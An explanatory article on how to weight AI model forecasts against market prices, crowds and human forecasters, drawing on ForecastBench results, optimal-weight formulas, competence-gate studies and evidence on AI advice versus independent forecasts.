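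## Combining AI forecasts with those of people and markets

ForecastBench also compares AI systems with superforecasters, and the gap between them has closed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led the best model by 0.017 in Brier score, about a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, names systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Half of each test consists of questions that a program generates from data such as share prices, and 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in a preliminary leaderboard. The other half comes from prediction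 markets and forecasting websites, and on those questions Cassi AI's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median.

The human forecasts in this comparison are old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the test's published data, notes that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but its objection is fair, since team discussion clearly helped in the IARPA tournaments.

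Newer contests also suggest rough parity. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the best bots had caught up with professionals in FutureEval, run by Metaculus, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus' summer cup in August 2026. People may keep an advantage on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters.

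On ForecastBench's market questions, people and AI systems usually saw a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due. Dominus compared 527 entrants with the price on the due date, which is slightly more accurate than the one they saw. After allowing for the number of tests, no entrant did significantly better than the due-date price, and 442 did significantly worse. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it significantly, with Brier scores better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017, respectively. Either lead would be significant if it were the only one tested.

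The institute also ran its own models on the same questions, with and without showing them the market price. Their typical scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.235 without the price and 0.102 with it. Copying the price would have scored better, at 0.085, so the models made a good forecast worse. An analyst who already has a market price therefore needs to know what a model adds to it, which the model's own score doesn't measure.

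### What a second forecast is worth

Let q be the market's forecast, m the model's and y the outcome (1 or 0). The analyst moves the market's forecast some fraction w of the way towards the model's:

combined forecast = q + w(m − q)

If the market gives an interest-rate cut 70%, the model gives it 55% and w is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The expected Brier score is the mean of (q − y + w(m − q))², which expands to

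mean of (y − q)² − 2w × mean of (y − q)(m − q) + w² × mean of (m − q)²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w* = mean of (y − q)(m − q) / mean of (m − q)²

w* is the slope from regressing the market's errors on the disagreement between the two forecasts, without an intercept. If outcomes tend to fall on the model's side of the market price, w* is positive. If the market's errors are unrelated to the disagreement, w* is zero, however good the model is.

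The formula also shows how the best weight depends on accuracy. Let D be the mean squared disagreement, and let B_q and B_m be the Brier scores of the market and the model. Setting w to 1 in the expansion gives the model's own score, and rearranging gives

w* = 1/2 − (B_m − B_q) / 2D

A model that is as accurate as the market should get half the weight. A less accurate model should still get some weight if its Brier score is worse than the market's by less than D, the mean squared difference between the two sets of forecasts. For example, if the market scores 0.076 and the model scores 0.095, the model should get some weight as long as D is greater than 0.019.

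| Typical disagreement (√D) | Best weight on the model | Combined Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 0.02 | 0.0760 |
| 16 points | 0.13 | 0.0756 |
| 20 points | 0.26 | 0.0732 |
| 25 points | 0.35 | 0.0684 |

Of two equally accurate models, the one that disagrees more with the market is more useful to combine with it. If the market price already reflected all of a model's information, a model that typically differed from the price by 20 points would score 0.04 worse than the market. This model typically differs by that much but scores only 0.019 worse, so it must have some information that the price doesn't reflect.

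A model can also get a positive weight without adding any information. Suppose a crowd forecasts 60% on questions where 45% of the events happen, and the model is a program that always answers 30%. The formula gives the program a weight of 0.5, because moving halfway towards 30% corrects the crowd's overestimate. To measure whether a model adds information, an analyst should therefore recalibrate the outside forecast first, then check whether the model still improves it.

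### Weights that depend on the competition

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, ran this test on 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions. Each had an outside forecast: a market price, a crowd's forecast or, for questions about statistical series, the average forecast of several standard statistical models. Four openly available AI models gave probabilities without seeing the outside forecast or any news.

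Tiwari and colleagues call the method a competence gate. It finds the weights on the five forecasts that would have given the lowest squared error on resolved questions. The weights must add up to one, but some can be negative. The method fits one set of weights to all the questions and a separate set to each source of outside forecasts. For a source with n resolved questions, it then uses n/(n + 50) times the source's own weights plus 50/(n + 50) times the overall weights. The same kind of shrinkage suits forecasters with short records. Finally, it recalibrates the combined forecast.

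| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best AI model alone | 0.0946 |
| Outside forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Combination with the same weights for every source | 0.0743 |
| Competence gate | 0.0732 |

The best model was 25% worse than the outside forecast, but combining the models with that forecast improved it by about 3%. The gain varied considerably between sources. None of four more flexible methods, including one based on decision trees, beat the gate by a statistically significant margin.

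| Outside forecast | Questions | Recalibrated | With AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, real money | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold, play money | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
| INFER, a forecasting website | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| Statistical models of US economic series | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 |
| Statistical models of financial prices | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 |

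The gains on Polymarket and on financial prices could easily be luck. For financial prices there was little to gain, because the outside forecast was barely better than always forecasting 50%. Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the market and crowd questions within each source by number of participants or trading volume. The AI models' total weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. This fits the idea that a busy market already reflects most of what a model could contribute, although busy and quiet questions may differ in other ways.

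On 1,173 later questions, the gain was about the same size, 0.0023, but the confidence interval included zero. Tiwari and colleagues estimate that a firm answer would need about 1,800 separate events. The models were also far behind the current best, with training data that ended in mid-2024 at the latest. Without news, they are very unlikely to have known about recent events that traders had missed. They more likely helped by adding general knowledge, such as base rates, and by cancelling some of the noise in quiet markets. A stronger system with a search engine might add more, or it might find the same news as the traders and add less. Alur and colleagues give some evidence that such a system can still help. Theirs was less accurate than the prices of heavily traded markets, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone.

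Tiwari and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence can't replace records of its past performance in deciding when to use its forecast. They compared pairs of questions, one on which a model beat the outside forecast and one on which it did not. The model's stated confidence was higher on the question where it beat the outside forecast 46% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. An estimate based on each model's past successes picked the right question 68% of the time.

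### When adding a person makes the forecast worse

The same logic applies when the model is the stronger forecaster and the analyst is considering adding a person's forecast. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had AI models and people rank 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. They measured accuracy by the correlation between each predicted ranking and the final ranking by money raised. People, including 346 managers recruited online and three investors with business degrees, scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. Combining its ranking with the best person's lowered the score to 0.67.

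That result is about what a plain average of the two rankings should give. If two rankings have accuracies of 0.74 and 0.45 and a correlation of r with each other, their average has an accuracy of about

(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 + 2r)

which is 0.67 when r is 0.58. The average would beat the model alone only if r were below about 0.29, so that the person and the model mostly ranked the projects differently. With r at 0.58, the best weight on the person is around 5%, not 50%. The tournament is therefore evidence against giving a much weaker forecaster an equal say, but not against giving that forecaster a small one. With only 30 projects, the fall from 0.74 to 0.67 could also be luck, and the researchers knew which model was best only after the results were in.

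People and models often make similar mistakes, which limits how much combining their forecasts can help. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that their errors on ForecastBench questions are positively correlated. In the paper's simulations, using the human forecast alone works best when the correlation is strong and the human forecast is precise.

Human and AI forecasters can also share a bias. Alexander writes that the top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI had solved one by the end of November. Some experts told Alexander that they see no special problem with forecasts about AI, and a single 5% event proves little. But if both groups do underestimate AI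 progress, combining their forecasts won't remove the bias, and the analyst would need an intercept fitted to past questions about AI.

### Earlier hybrid systems

Researchers combined human and machine forecasts before language models could forecast well. IARPA followed its earlier tournaments with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which teams built systems that combined people's forecasts with those of statistical models. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these systems, which 1,085 people used to forecast 398 questions over eight months. Some users could see a statistical model's forecast and others saw only the historical data. The system also included the machine forecasts in its average, weighted forecasters by skill and corrected for overconfidence. It was more accurate than a comparison group of people without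 machine forecasts, and skilled forecasters did better when they could see the model's forecast.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) corrected people and image-recognition programs separately in an experiment where both sorted distorted photographs into categories. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while the programs gave every category a numerical score. A person's "high" and a program's 0.9 are not on the same scale, so a Bayesian model estimated from past answers how often each was right and then combined them, allowing for correlation between the two. A person and a program together could beat two people or two programs even when one partner was less accurate, as long as the gap in accuracy stayed below a limit. That limit was higher when their confidence was less correlated. The same condition appears in the formula for w*, where a weaker forecaster has to disagree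 enough to be worth including.

### Separate forecasts or advice

Benjamin and colleagues' system used machine forecasts in two ways, as advice to people and as extra forecasts in the average. Advice is easier to organise and helps the person who receives it. But if a hundred people adjust towards the same AI forecast, its error enters all their answers, and averaging can no longer remove it.

Suppose each person's forecast has an error variance of 1 and the model's has 0.25, with all errors independent. A person who sees the model's forecast does best to put 80% of the weight on it, which cuts their error variance to 0.20. The table compares the average of these people's forecasts with the forecast an analyst gets by averaging the forecasts of people who haven't seen the model's, then combining that average with the model's forecast using the best weights.

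| People | Average after everyone has seen the model's forecast | Separate forecasts, combined by the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Everyone in the middle column acted sensibly, but together they gave the model 80% of the weight, and the average of a hundred people's forecasts should have had nearly all of it. The difference is smaller if people's errors are already correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two people's errors, the figures for a hundred people are 0.17 and 0.14.

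Tiwari and colleagues measured this effect in AI models that received advice. Seeing the outside forecast improved the models' Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098, but their typical disagreement with it fell from 13 to 7 points, and they could improve on it by only half as much. The 2024 study *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* similarly found that seeing the median human forecast improved models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but that simply averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better.

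The same thing happened among people in the Good Judgment Project. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that two members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors, so the errors spread through access to each other's answers rather than through a common method. The teams were still more accurate than people working alone, so the benefit of sharing information can outweigh the harm from shared errors.

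The evidence on human forecasters with AI assistants is also mixed. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave people either an assistant designed to offer good forecasting advice or one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both assistants improved individual accuracy, and the researchers found no consistent sign that they made the crowd's combined forecast worse.

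A comparison outside forecasting is less favourable to advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two procedures on ten sets of judgments, from tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. In one, a person saw the AI's answer and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI answered separately, and if they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer decided. The separate procedure was more accurate on all ten sets, by 4.5 percentage points overall. When a correct AI answer contradicted a person's own, advised people adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person agreed with it 71% of the time. Advised people rejected wrong AI answers more often, 80% of the time compared with 47% for the second person. But the AI was right in most disagreements, so the second person helped more often. The separate procedure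 needed an extra judgment in 22% to 49% of cases. All these judgments were yes-or-no answers, not probabilities. In a further comparison, where the AI also explained its answers to the people it advised, the separate procedure did worse in three of 16 tests. All three were on hotel reviews, where people on their own could barely tell fake from genuine.

Human forecasts that are independent of AI are becoming harder to get because, as de Neufville notes, top human forecasters already use AI to find information. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes an AI system that many people consult privately as a new form of social influence. Using different systems gives only limited protection, since the paper finds a correlation of about 0.77 between the errors of three models. A website could ask people for a forecast before showing them an AI system's, and then let them revise their own. The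 analyst could then combine the independent forecasts, and also measure how far each person moved and whether the revisions improved accuracy.
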